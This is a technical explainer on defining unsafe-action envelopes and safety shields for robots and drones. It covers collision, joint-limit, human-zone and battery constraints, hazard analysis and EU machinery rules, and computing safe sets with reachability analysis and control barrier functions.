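# Defining unsafe-action envelopes for robots and drones: collision, joint limits, human zones and battery floors

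## What an envelope is and how a shield uses it

An unsafe-action envelope is the written boundary between what a robot may do and what it must never do. A program called a shield, or a safety filter in control engineering, enforces this boundary. It sits between the robot's motors and its controller, the program that decides many times a second what the motors do next. Each time the controller proposes an action, the shield checks it against the envelope, then executes it, alters it or replaces it.

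Shields matter more now because engineers increasingly train controllers instead of writing them, and a trained controller comes with no proof that it is safe. Penalising collisions during training may make them rarer, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this does not guarantee the controller will never choose an unsafe action. A shield can also be added to an existing controller. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added one to a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Without retraining the model, they raised its collision avoidance rate on the SafeLIBERO benchmark from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks with the shield than without it.

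### The parts

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed methods developed in separate research communities and found the same mechanism in all of them. Their vocabulary is a good starting point.

The *state*, x, is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed and the positions of the things around it. The *action*, u, is whatever the robot can set at each control cycle, such as a motor torque or a commanded speed. The *disturbance*, d, is everything the designer cannot predict, including wind, worn motors and modelling error. A model f gives the next state, x′ = f(x, u, d).

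The controller and the shield both work from a *sensor estimate* of x, not x itself. The estimate is noisy and has gaps wherever something blocks the view.

The shield has a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and an intervention rule, which determines what happens if the monitor finds the action unsafe. It also has a *fallback*, which is the action the robot executes when the shield rejects the proposed one. Ground robots usually brake, but a drone may have to land.

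### A robot 0.3 metres from a wall

Suppose there is 0.3 m of clear floor between a robot and a wall. The *failure set* is the set of states that are themselves the harm, here contact with the wall. The robot is not in that set, but whether it is safe depends on its speed. A robot moving at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses a = 5 m/s² in its worked example. With that braking, 0.3 m is enough for any speed up to 1.73 m/s, but at 2 m/s the robot needs 0.4 m. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from this instant, it will hit the wall 0.2 s later at 1 m/s.

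The failure set is surrounded by a larger set of states in which failure has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented. Könighofer and colleagues call these states dangerous, and Hess and colleagues call them potential collision states. The states outside both sets are *viable*, meaning that some permitted sequence of actions from them avoids the failure set forever. A designer who writes only "distance to the wall must stay above zero" has described the failure set, and a shield that tests only that condition will intervene too late to help.

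Actions are a separate matter again. Slow the robot to 1.5 m/s, still 0.3 m out. It needs 0.225 m to stop, so its state is viable. Now let the controller propose to hold that speed, and let it decide ten times a second. One cycle later the robot has 0.15 m left and still needs 0.225 m. It has touched nothing, yet the action has used up the last way out, and this is the action the shield must reject. (At twenty decisions a second the same proposal would just pass, since the robot would end the cycle with exactly 0.225 m in hand. The control rate is part of the envelope whether or not anyone writes it down.)

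Disturbances enlarge the set of lost states. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. One cell of open air beside a building counts as dangerous because the drone can go north or east from there, and the wind can push it into the building either way. For a robot braking in front of a flat wall, one line of algebra gives the boundary of the viable states. For most robots, the boundary has to be computed, for example with reachability analysis or a control barrier function.

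### Correctness and minimum interference

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out what a shield should guarantee. They compute the shield before the robot runs, using a specification of what must never happen and an abstraction, which is a deliberately coarse model of how the surroundings can respond. They prove that the shield has two properties. *Correctness* means that no sequence of events the controller, shield and environment can produce together breaks the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. *Minimum interference* means that the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

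Their worked example is a water tank, which shows the planning ahead better than most robot examples. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second with no outflow adds 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99, or from 94 to the forbidden 100. The 93-litre threshold follows from the limits and the model, without anyone having written it into the specification.

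"Minimum" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Alshiekh and colleagues show that every action the shield blocks could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. That may not be the real environment. If water always flows out of the actual tank at half a litre a second, the shield still blocks the action at 94, because the model permits an outflow of zero. A vague model therefore gives a shield that interferes a great deal but is still minimal by this definition.

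A shield is more *permissive* the more actions it allows the controller to take. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in every state. This shield is unique and equals the union of all correct shields. The union is correct because any action that a correct shield allows leads only to viable states, from which the system can, by definition, continue safely.

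Hess and colleagues simulate a controller that never brakes, starting 8 m from an obstacle at 6 m/s. The most permissive shield does nothing for the first 4.4 m, then applies full braking 3.6 m from the obstacle, the last point at which it can still prevent a collision. Passengers would find this very unpleasant. Hsu and colleagues add that a controller which keeps pushing at the boundary can cause rapid switching between its own actions and the shield's, and that many designers therefore accept a less permissive shield that intervenes earlier and more gently. They value the most permissive shield because one team can write it without knowing the task, another can write the controller without thinking about safety, and the robot can still reach the best performance that safety allows.

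That result holds when the specification forbids the harm outright, which is sometimes too strict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that delivers a package among buildings while gusts push it off course with a probability of 5%. A shield that accepts no risk makes the drone take a longer route. Shields that accept a 3% or 5% risk of a crash over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learns faster and earns more reward.

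*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a small example that a shield cannot always have both properties when the safety limit is a probability. A coin flip sends a robot into one of two corridors, each offering one action that certainly ends in a crash, and the specification allows a crash in at most half of all runs. A controller that takes the bad action in only one of the corridors meets the specification, but one that takes it in both always crashes. The shield observes only one corridor per run, so it must either block a controller that was within the limit or let through one that was not. No algorithm can avoid this, so a designer who writes "with probability at most" into an envelope has to choose which property to weaken.

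### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A shield can act before or after the controller selects an action. Alshiekh and colleagues call these designs preemptive and post-posed; the usual terms in later work are pre-shield and post-shield.

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions, and the controller picks from it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software in which this list is a yes/no mask over the actions at every step of training. Leaving the choice to the controller helps learning, but the learning algorithm has to be able to accept a mask.

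A post-shield lets the controller choose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works even with a controller that nobody can retrain. If the controller ranks its possible actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Continuous movements can't be listed and ranked, so the shield looks for a safe action close to the one the controller chose. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that changes each commanded movement of the gripper as little as possible, and triggers an emergency stop if no safe movement exists.

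If a post-shield corrects every unsafe action the controller proposes during training, and the controller still receives the reward, training doesn't discourage the controller from proposing unsafe actions. Penalizing those proposals helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the trained controller may still make them, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

Heck and colleagues show how to convert a pre-shield into a post-shield and the reverse, so the choice between them matters less for safety than it may seem. The actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged make up a pre-shield's list of allowed actions. A designer can turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing forbidden actions.

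According to Hsu and colleagues, every safety filter relies on this replacement rule, or fallback, even if the robot never executes it. The shield accepts an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards, so a fallback that works at the start also works at every later step. They apply this to a robot in a building it has not mapped, with plain braking as the fallback. The shield rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a stop within space that its sensors have already found to be free. This is enough to keep the robot safe from static obstacles, including those it has not yet seen.

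Sometimes the robot ends up outside the viable states because the model was wrong or someone pushed it. No action is safe then, so the designer needs a last resort. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs are sound, and the robot at the wall can still crash in several ways that do not contradict them.

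If the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s² where the model assumes 5, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.375 m to stop, and the shield will accept some states as viable when the robot can no longer stop in time. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a run counts as a win for the shield once the environment departs from the abstraction, because the shield is guaranteed to work only in environments that fit the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that the shield's behaviour in those situations is undefined. Its driving-simulator experiments relied on a conservative model that matched reality most of the time and needed tuning for each application.

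The model also includes assumptions about other agents. Brorholt and colleagues describe a column of cars in which each car controls only its own acceleration. A car in the middle cannot stop the car behind from ramming it, so no correct shield exists for the middle car unless the designer assumes that the follower's shield prevents that collision.

If the rangefinder reads 0.3 m when the true distance is 0.2 m, even the robot at 1.5 m/s can no longer avoid a collision. The problem is worse with cameras. A shield can keep the robot out of every state marked "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, but it cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the object.

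The hazard may also be missing from the envelope. A shield whose failure set contains only walls won't stop a robot from driving off a staircase. Hess and colleagues, who write with industrial safety standards in mind, insist that a filter, which enforces the results of hazard identification, does not replace it.

A safety guarantee for a robot means that a particular kind of failure will not occur under stated conditions. Hsu and colleagues rightly say that some critics misread such guarantees when they dismiss them as a fantasy of absolute safety. The conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, include the terrain, the weather and the behaviour of nearby people. An assessor should spend at least as long on these conditions as on the proof.

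### Four families of constraint

Most envelopes for robots and drones use four kinds of constraint, and the distinction between failures, lost states and unsafe actions applies to each.

| Family | The failure itself | A state already lost | An action to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The robot touches a wall | 0.3 m away at 2 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking | Holding 1.5 m/s at 0.3 m for another tenth of a second |
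| Joint limits | An arm's elbow slams into its mechanical stop | The elbow is swinging towards the stop too fast for its motor to halt it | Adding speed towards the stop when only full braking would do |
| Human zones | A moving arm strikes a person | A person stands within the arm's stopping distance, in its path | Speeding up as somebody walks into reach |
| Battery floor | The battery runs out in the air | Three minutes of charge left, four minutes to the nearest landing place | Flying further out with just enough charge to return |

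The families differ in how much time passes between entering a lost state and the harm. It is a fifth of a second in the wall example and three minutes for the drone in the table, which keeps flying with nothing visibly wrong during that time.

Forbidding too much is also a design failure. A robot that never moves never collides, but Hsu and colleagues remark that its buyer may well return it. Prototype self-driving cars had a milder form of this problem. When they could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway, they took the off-ramp.

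## From a list of hazards to constraints a machine can check

Before writing an envelope, engineers have to work out what could go wrong. For machinery, they usually follow ISO 12100, an international standard on risk assessment. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard's terms as a sequence. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy box. A *hazardous situation* exposes a person to the hazard, for example when someone stands under the box while a robot arm holds it up. *Harm* is the injury that may result.

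A designer can write an envelope to forbid only the harmful event or also the hazardous situation that leads to it. If a robot is carrying a box, an envelope that only forbids dropping it still allows the robot to hold it over a person. Forbidding that as well is stricter, but it protects people even if the gripper fails. Obi and colleagues take the stricter approach, counting a command as safe only if the robot enters no foreseeable hazardous situation while carrying it out.

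Turning such a chain into code takes seven steps. The designer defines the task and its foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, identifies the harm each could cause, and chooses a quantity the robot can measure. The designer then writes the predicate (a test on that quantity that returns safe or unsafe), specifies the sensor that measures the quantity, and decides whether the constraint is absolute or the task may override it.

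### Fixing the task and listing the hazards

Suppose a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and an arm is intended to pick boxes of up to 3 kg from shelves and carry them to a packing table, along aisles where people also walk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse as well, meaning unintended use that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For this robot, that includes people riding on the base or hanging bags on the arm. Both belong in the analysis because they add weight, and the weight of a passenger may lengthen the robot's stopping distance.

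*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes the ISO 12100 procedures for identifying hazards as generic and not suited to the specific difficulties of robots. In practice, analysts often rely on their own reasoning, expert knowledge and checklists, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023).

A more systematic option is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adapts it to robots. The analyst draws diagrams of how people use the robot, which messages pass between them and which states the robot moves through. The analyst then uses a table of guide words to imagine how each element could deviate. For example, the message "release the box" might never arrive, arrive twice or arrive too early. If it arrives too early, the robot drops its load. The analyst records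 causes, consequences and recommendations for each deviation. The main limitation is that turning the finished tables into hazards still takes a lot of expertise, including judging the right level of detail.

The level of detail in a hazard list matters. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes two accidents involving the same model of security robot. One robot drove into a fallen toddler it had failed to detect, and another fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain. A hazard list with the entries "person" and "obstacle" would look complete to many readers, but it omits the stairs and doesn't specify that the person might be a small child lying on the floor.

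Obi and colleagues use a language model to write the first draft of the list. Their system, SafeGate, has the model examine each command at three levels: the task alone, the task in this particular place, and the task for this particular user. At each level the model checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes twelve combinations. A robotics engineer is most likely to miss the consequential hazards, which come from actions that are harmless in themselves but leave a danger behind. For example, the warehouse robot could set a box down in the aisle without hitting anything, and somebody may trip over the box an hour later.

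SafeGate then matches each hazard against a library of hand-written templates that contain the actual conditions. If the model reports a hazard that no template covers, the system blocks the command until somebody writes one. Hand-made lists should likewise keep a hazard without a predicate as an open item, because deleting it makes the envelope look complete when it isn't. A hazard that neither the model nor the engineer identifies still never reaches the library.

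### From a named harm to a predicate

Some collisions are harmful and others are not. If a robot's base bumps a shelf at walking pace, stock may fall on someone, whereas a gripper brushing against cardboard does no damage. Designers need to specify the harm, not just list "collision", to determine which contacts matter and how fast is too fast.

The next step is to find a quantity that the robot can measure and that indicates the hazard. To avoid dropping a box, for example, the robot can measure how hard its fingers press. Suppose two fingers hold a 3 kg box by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Each finger must then press with at least 3 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 29 N to stop the box sliding. Requiring at least 45 N leaves a margin of about 50%. A coefficient of 0.5 may be right for dry cardboard but wrong for shrink-wrap, so the designer should write that assumption down beside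 the predicate.

A usable predicate states its units, which part of the robot it applies to, and what it returns when the reading is missing. If the laser scanner has sent nothing for half a second, the comparison "distance greater than 0.5 m" can still pass using the old value. The predicate should return "unsafe" once a reading is older than a stated limit.

Naming the sensor behind each predicate shows which predicates the machine cannot evaluate. A scanner mounted at knee height may miss a child lying on the floor, however carefully the designer chose the distance in the rule. A sensor that detects people only up to 2 m away cannot support a rule that requires detecting them at 3 m.

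Finally, the designer decides whether the constraint is absolute. An absolute constraint goes into the shield, while one that may give way becomes a penalty that the controller weighs when it plans, so a late delivery can outweigh it. The designer can choose by asking whether anybody would accept the harm in exchange for finishing the job. Nobody would accept a crushed hand, so the constraint that prevents one is absolute. Most operators would accept a robot that occasionally needs a push to its charger, so its battery floor can be a penalty.

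### The forms a constraint can take

A limit on *state* restricts where the robot is and how it is moving, such as keeping the elbow within its range or the base out of the loading bay. A limit on *action* restricts a command, such as forbidding the gripper to open unless the box is resting on something. SafeGate's contracts for each task use both. *Invariants* must hold in every state, *guards* must hold before a particular action starts, and *abort conditions* halt the robot immediately when met.

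To enforce a time limit such as "no longer than two seconds in the doorway", the shield starts a timer when the robot enters and resets it when the robot leaves. The timer becomes part of the state, and the rule becomes an ordinary limit on its value. The rule also implies a minimum speed. A robot 0.8 m long passing through a wall 0.2 m thick has some part of itself in the doorway for 1 m of travel, so it must average at least 0.5 m/s. If it has to slow to 0.3 m/s for a person on the far side, the crossing takes 3.3 seconds and breaks the rule. The shield therefore has to check the far side before it lets the robot in.

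A rule that requires the robot to do something also needs a deadline. No shield can enforce "the robot must eventually return to its charger", because there is no moment when the robot has definitely broken the rule.

Most envelopes require *all* of their predicates to hold at once, but some hazards arise only from a combination of conditions. One of the rules Masson studied, for a KUKA mobile manipulator, is that the arm must not be extended while the base is moving above a set speed. The state is therefore safe if the base is at or below that speed, the arm is folded, or both. Designers make mistakes here because negating the forbidden state turns its "and" into an "or".

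We can write each predicate as a score h that is zero or positive when the predicate holds. "All of these" then means that the minimum score is at least zero, and "any of these" means that the maximum is. For example, a rule might require a robot either to keep its speed v at or below 0.5 m/s or to keep its arm folded to a reach r of at most 0.4 m. Dividing by the limits puts the scores on a common scale: h₁ = (0.5 − v)/0.5 for speed and h₂ = (0.4 − r)/0.4 for reach. A robot driving at 1.2 m/s with its arm at 0.3 m scores −1.4 and +0.25. The maximum is positive, so the state is safe. Taking the minimum by mistake would stop the robot every time it drove at normal speed, even with its arm folded.

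Contact needs its own kind of constraint, because a robot can't pick up a box without touching it. The designer lists which pairs of objects may touch and in which phase of the task. The fingers may touch the target box while grasping, the held box may touch the shelf while the arm lifts it off or sets it down, and no other pair may touch. (Contact with people has separate limits on force and pressure.) Once the robot has gripped the box, the box moves with the arm, so the shield must include the box's corners in every collision check. If the camera picks out the wrong object as the target, the shield will permit contact with something it should have protected.

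### The warehouse robot as a table

The following rows apply the seven steps, using illustrative numbers for a base that brakes at 2 m/s² and an elbow that brakes at 200°/s². The shield evaluates each predicate on the state the proposed action would lead to.

| Hazard | Harm | Measured quantity | Safe when | Sensor | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf collision | The base hits a rack and stock falls on somebody | Clearance d ahead of the base; speed v | d ≥ v²/4 + 0.1 m | Laser scanner, wheel encoders | Yes |
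| Joint limit | The elbow hits its mechanical stop and breaks a gearbox | Travel left φ, in degrees; joint speed ω, in degrees per second | φ ≥ ω²/400 + 3° | Joint encoder | Yes |
| Person nearby | The robot strikes or crushes a person | Distance p from the person to the nearest part of the robot | p ≥ S(v), the separation required at the current speed | Safety-rated scanner that covers the floor | Yes |
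| Dropped load | The box lands on a foot | Finger force F; tilt of the box | While holding: F ≥ 45 N and tilt ≤ 20° | Force sensors in the fingers, arm encoders | Yes |
| Low battery | The robot stops in an aisle and blocks it | Charge left | Charge ≥ need to reach the charger + 10% of capacity | Battery monitor, map | No, unless it is holding a box or blocking an exit |

The constraint in the shelf row requires 0.46 m of clearance at 1.2 m/s but little more than 0.1 m at very low speed, so the robot can still dock beside a shelf. The formulas leave out sensor error and the delay of the control cycle, which need their own margins. The tilt limit in the fourth row comes from another of Masson's rules for the KUKA robot, that a gripped box must not tilt past a set angle.

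The battery row would look different for a drone, because the harm is a fall from the air and the constraint is absolute. Machines with the same hazard and sensor can differ in the harm that results, so designers need to check the harm before copying a row from one robot to another.

Power also links two of the rows. If the battery dies while the robot is holding a box, the fingers may open, and the shield may have lost power too. The European Union's regulation requires that a power interruption not let a held piece fall. A gripper that springs shut without power solves this better than any predicate. Under the regulation's general order of preference, manufacturers first eliminate a hazard through design, as with the spring, then add protective measures, such as a shield, for what remains, and then warn users about the rest.

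### Two rows that fail

These two rows might survive a quick review.

| Hazard | Harm | Measured quantity | Safe when | Sensor | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | Injury | Closeness | The robot is behaving carefully around people | Camera | Yes |
| Shelf collision | Damage to stock | Distance from any part of the robot to any shelf | Distance ≥ 0.5 m at all times | Depth camera | Yes |

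No program can evaluate the upper row, because "closeness" has no unit and "carefully" has no threshold. Two engineers would implement it differently. Usually somebody has copied the line from the risk assessment, where it was a sensible aim, without choosing a quantity to measure.

The lower row is precise, and a shield can enforce it without error, but it also prevents the robot from ever picking up a box, because the gripper has to reach into the shelf. The fix is to make the base's required clearance depend on speed, as in the first table, and to allow the gripper to touch its target.

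Such mistakes can be harder to spot when the predicate is reasonable but the shield has too few ways to act on it. For the rule about the extended arm, Masson's software searched for a strategy that used only the brakes and found one that was safe but prevented useful behaviour. A shield that cannot stop the arm from unfolding has to keep the base slow in case the arm unfolds. Once the engineers added a second intervention, the software found a strategy that was safe and usable.

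*Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Masson did the work, describes a remedy that deserves wider use. Engineers list what the robot must still be able to do alongside what it must never do. For example, a mobile robot must always be able to return to a moving state. Software then looks for rules that satisfy both lists and reports when none exist. If engineers had listed "reach any box on any shelf" for the warehouse robot, they would have caught the bad row before anybody built anything.

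Formal proof doesn't catch either mistake. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for people and robots working together that runs the same program the proof assistant Lean has verified. That removes a source of error, since a hand-coded copy of a verified rule can differ from the original. But the proof covers the policy as written, so a policy that keeps the gripper out of every shelf would pass.

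### What ISO 10218 and the Machinery Regulation require

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The part for integrators, the firms that install robots, used to cover the robot *system*, meaning the robot, its tool and its peripherals. It now covers the robot *application*, which also includes the workpiece, the task program and the machines that support the task. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the application, so an arm that hands over knives needs a different envelope from an identical arm that hands over foam blocks.

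Both parts of the new edition refer to ISO 12100 for the method of risk assessment. The integrators' part expands the list of tasks to consider from 10 to 22, which now includes commissioning, software integration, changes to the application and disposal. For example, if a warehouse starts stocking glass bottles, the workpiece has changed, so the dropped-load row needs to be reviewed even though the robot is the same.

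It is less clear whether the standard covers the warehouse robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition excludes the integration of robots onto mobile platforms but adds mobile platforms to its definition of an industrial robot. They read the new definition as extending the standard to platforms that carry arms. A designer of such a machine should check the scope clause before relying on the standard.

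The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III requires a risk assessment similar to the procedure above: determine the limits of the machine, including misuse, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, then eliminate or reduce them. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy, section 1.2.1 also requires that the control system not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

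In effect, this requires the manufacturer to write an envelope. The movement space is easy to express as predicates, such as a geofence (a virtual boundary) for the base and reach limits for the arm. The task is harder to define because a vision-language-action model can take any written instruction, so somebody has to state which instructions count as the task. One way to enforce that definition is to check every command before execution, as SafeGate does.

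The same section requires manufacturers to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot that keeps learning may therefore adopt a faster route only if it does not reduce its safe distance. Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

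The regulation does not define "self-evolving" in its main list of definitions or in the one in Annex III. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, a testing company's commentary, warns that the term may cover pre-trained models that adapt during operation as well as systems that go on learning after delivery. The definition matters for the shield because Annex I places self-evolving machine-learning components that ensure safety functions in Part A, the list of categories with serious potential risk and a special conformity procedure. A learned controller inside a fixed, hand-written shield may stay off that list if the shield alone ensures safety, which is a practical reason to keep machine learning out of the shield. A shield without machine learning is still not exempt from scrutiny, because Part B of the same annex lists logic units that ensure safety functions and devices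 that detect people.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Legged robots and drones fit this framework less well. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a trade magazine's guide, reported in September that none of the five ISO texts the guide reviewed for humanoid and legged robots had been published yet. Makers of these robots must therefore meet the regulation without a finished standard to follow. The regulation excludes means of transport by air, as well as aeronautical products where EU aviation law already covers the same requirements. A drone designer can use the same seven steps but will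 find most of the legal limits in aviation rules.

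## Computing where the shield must step in

The warehouse robot's shelf rule asks for a clearance of v²/4 + 0.1 m, as if the brakes took hold the moment the laser scanner picked up a shelf. In practice the scan is already slightly old when it arrives, the program takes time to run, and the brakes take time to build up force. If these delays add up to a reaction time t, the robot covers v·t at its old speed before it starts to slow. It then brakes at a constant rate a for v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a), and the full stopping distance is

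D = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 s and 2 m/s² of braking, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m to stop. At 3 m/s it needs 0.60 + 2.25 = 2.85 m. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

The formula assumes a steady speed during the reaction time. If the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² when the shelf comes into view, it needs 1.04 m to stop instead of 0.86 m.

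A shield can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed from which the robot can stop in a clear distance D. This is √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t, which comes to 1.64 m/s for one metre of clear floor. For a robot driving straight at a fixed wall, that curve is the whole boundary. (A similar bound applies to an arm's joint swinging towards its mechanical stop.)

### Viable states in general

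The stopping formula works because braking always helps and a stationary robot stays safe, but many machines lack one or both of these properties. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, compare several shields on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The pendulum must stay within 0.3 radians (17°) of vertical and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. It has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m, so gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 20·sin θ newton-metres at an angle θ. The motor can supply at most 3 newton-metres, so it can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is within its limits, but the motor can't stop it from falling past 0.3 radians.

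To find the boundary for a machine like this, engineers look for a *control-invariant* set, meaning a set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the machine inside the set forever. Any such set can serve as the envelope if it contains no failure states. The largest one that qualifies is the set of all viable states. A smaller set leaves the machine less freedom but may be much easier to find.

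If a candidate set has a smooth boundary, the machine stays inside it exactly when its motion at every boundary point is inwards or along the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this test to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The methods below differ mainly in how they find a set that passes the test.

### Reachability as a game

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the viable states themselves. It treats safety as a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions to avoid failure and the other chooses disturbances to cause it.

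The designer first gives each state x a score ℓ(x), usually its distance from the failure set, with negative values inside the set. The computation then works backwards from the end of the game. When no moves remain, the value V of a state is simply its score. Each further round adds one earlier move:

V_new(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V_old(x′) }, where x′ = f(x, u, d)

For each action u, the computer finds the disturbance d that leads to the worst next state. It then picks the action with the best worst case and compares that result with the current state's score. It repeats this for every state until the values stop changing.

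The disturbance player moves second and already knows the robot's action, because a guarantee has to cover the worst gust that could occur for the action the drone has chosen. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that this order does not mean the wind reacts to the drone.

A small example illustrates the rounds. A robot drives along a strip of cells towards a wall, moving a whole number of cells per step. Braking reduces its speed by 2, but a slippery floor may add 1 back, and the robot then moves at its new speed. Suppose it has 2 free cells ahead and a speed of 3.

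- Before the first round, V is 2, the number of free cells.
- After one round, V is 0. In the worst case the robot slows only to 2 and uses up both cells, which is not yet a collision.
- After two rounds, V is −1. With no free cells and a speed of 2, the robot slows only to 1 and hits the wall.

The state is lost, and a robot at speed 3 needs 3 free cells. If the brakes always worked fully, it would need only 1, so the possibility of a slippery floor adds 2 cells.

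The minimum with ℓ(x) is also needed because, without it, a path that passed through a wall and ended on clear floor would count as safe. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the *backward reachable set*, the states from which failure can occur exactly at the end of a period, from the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which failure can occur at any time during the period. Software can compute either, but a shield needs the tube because it must prevent failure throughout the period.

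The computation gives the viable states, where V is zero or more, and the best evasive action in each. The shield executes a proposed action if V stays at zero or above even under the worst disturbance, and otherwise executes the evasive action. Because a computer only approximates V, designers usually set the threshold slightly above zero. Wabersich and colleagues used 0.02 for the pendulum.

### Why the cost grows so fast

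The computer stores V at every point of a grid, and each extra state variable multiplies the number of points. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. A drone model that includes position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates has twelve.

Faster hardware helps below that limit. These computations used to take minutes or hours, so engineers ran them before deployment. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a standard three-variable problem, in which one vehicle evades another, in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points it took 222 milliseconds, which is too slow for a robot that makes even five decisions a second.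 They acknowledge that the exponential growth remains.

Computing speed matters because each map is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles. Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the computer has to solve the problem again if that arrangement changes, for example when somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle.

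Engineers can get around the limit by splitting the model into smaller parts, as Bansal and colleagues report for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. They can also filter a simpler command. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a shield that adjusts a humanoid's forward, sideways and turning speeds and leaves the joints to the walking controller.

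Another option is to train a neural network to estimate V. The network in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) takes more than 16,000 input values and avoided collisions on a physical model car. But Hsu and colleagues warn that shields built on such networks have no guarantee. A network can overestimate or underestimate V, and Jang and Xiao note that it can classify an unusual arrangement of obstacles as safe when it isn't. They train their network to approach the true safe set from the cautious side. An assessor should test a learned V, because the proof behind the grid method does not apply to it.

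### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the designer gives up on finding the largest safe set and proposes a smaller one. The proposal takes the form of a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set, like the scores in the previous section. The shield then limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes when the robot takes action u in state x. The function α is increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = k·h, where k is a positive constant, and with that choice h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, which is Nagumo's test. If a knock pushes the robot outside, h is negative and the condition requires h to rise, so the robot returns.

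At every control cycle the shield looks for the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the actuator limits

For most robots ḣ is linear in u, so the search is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably at this size.

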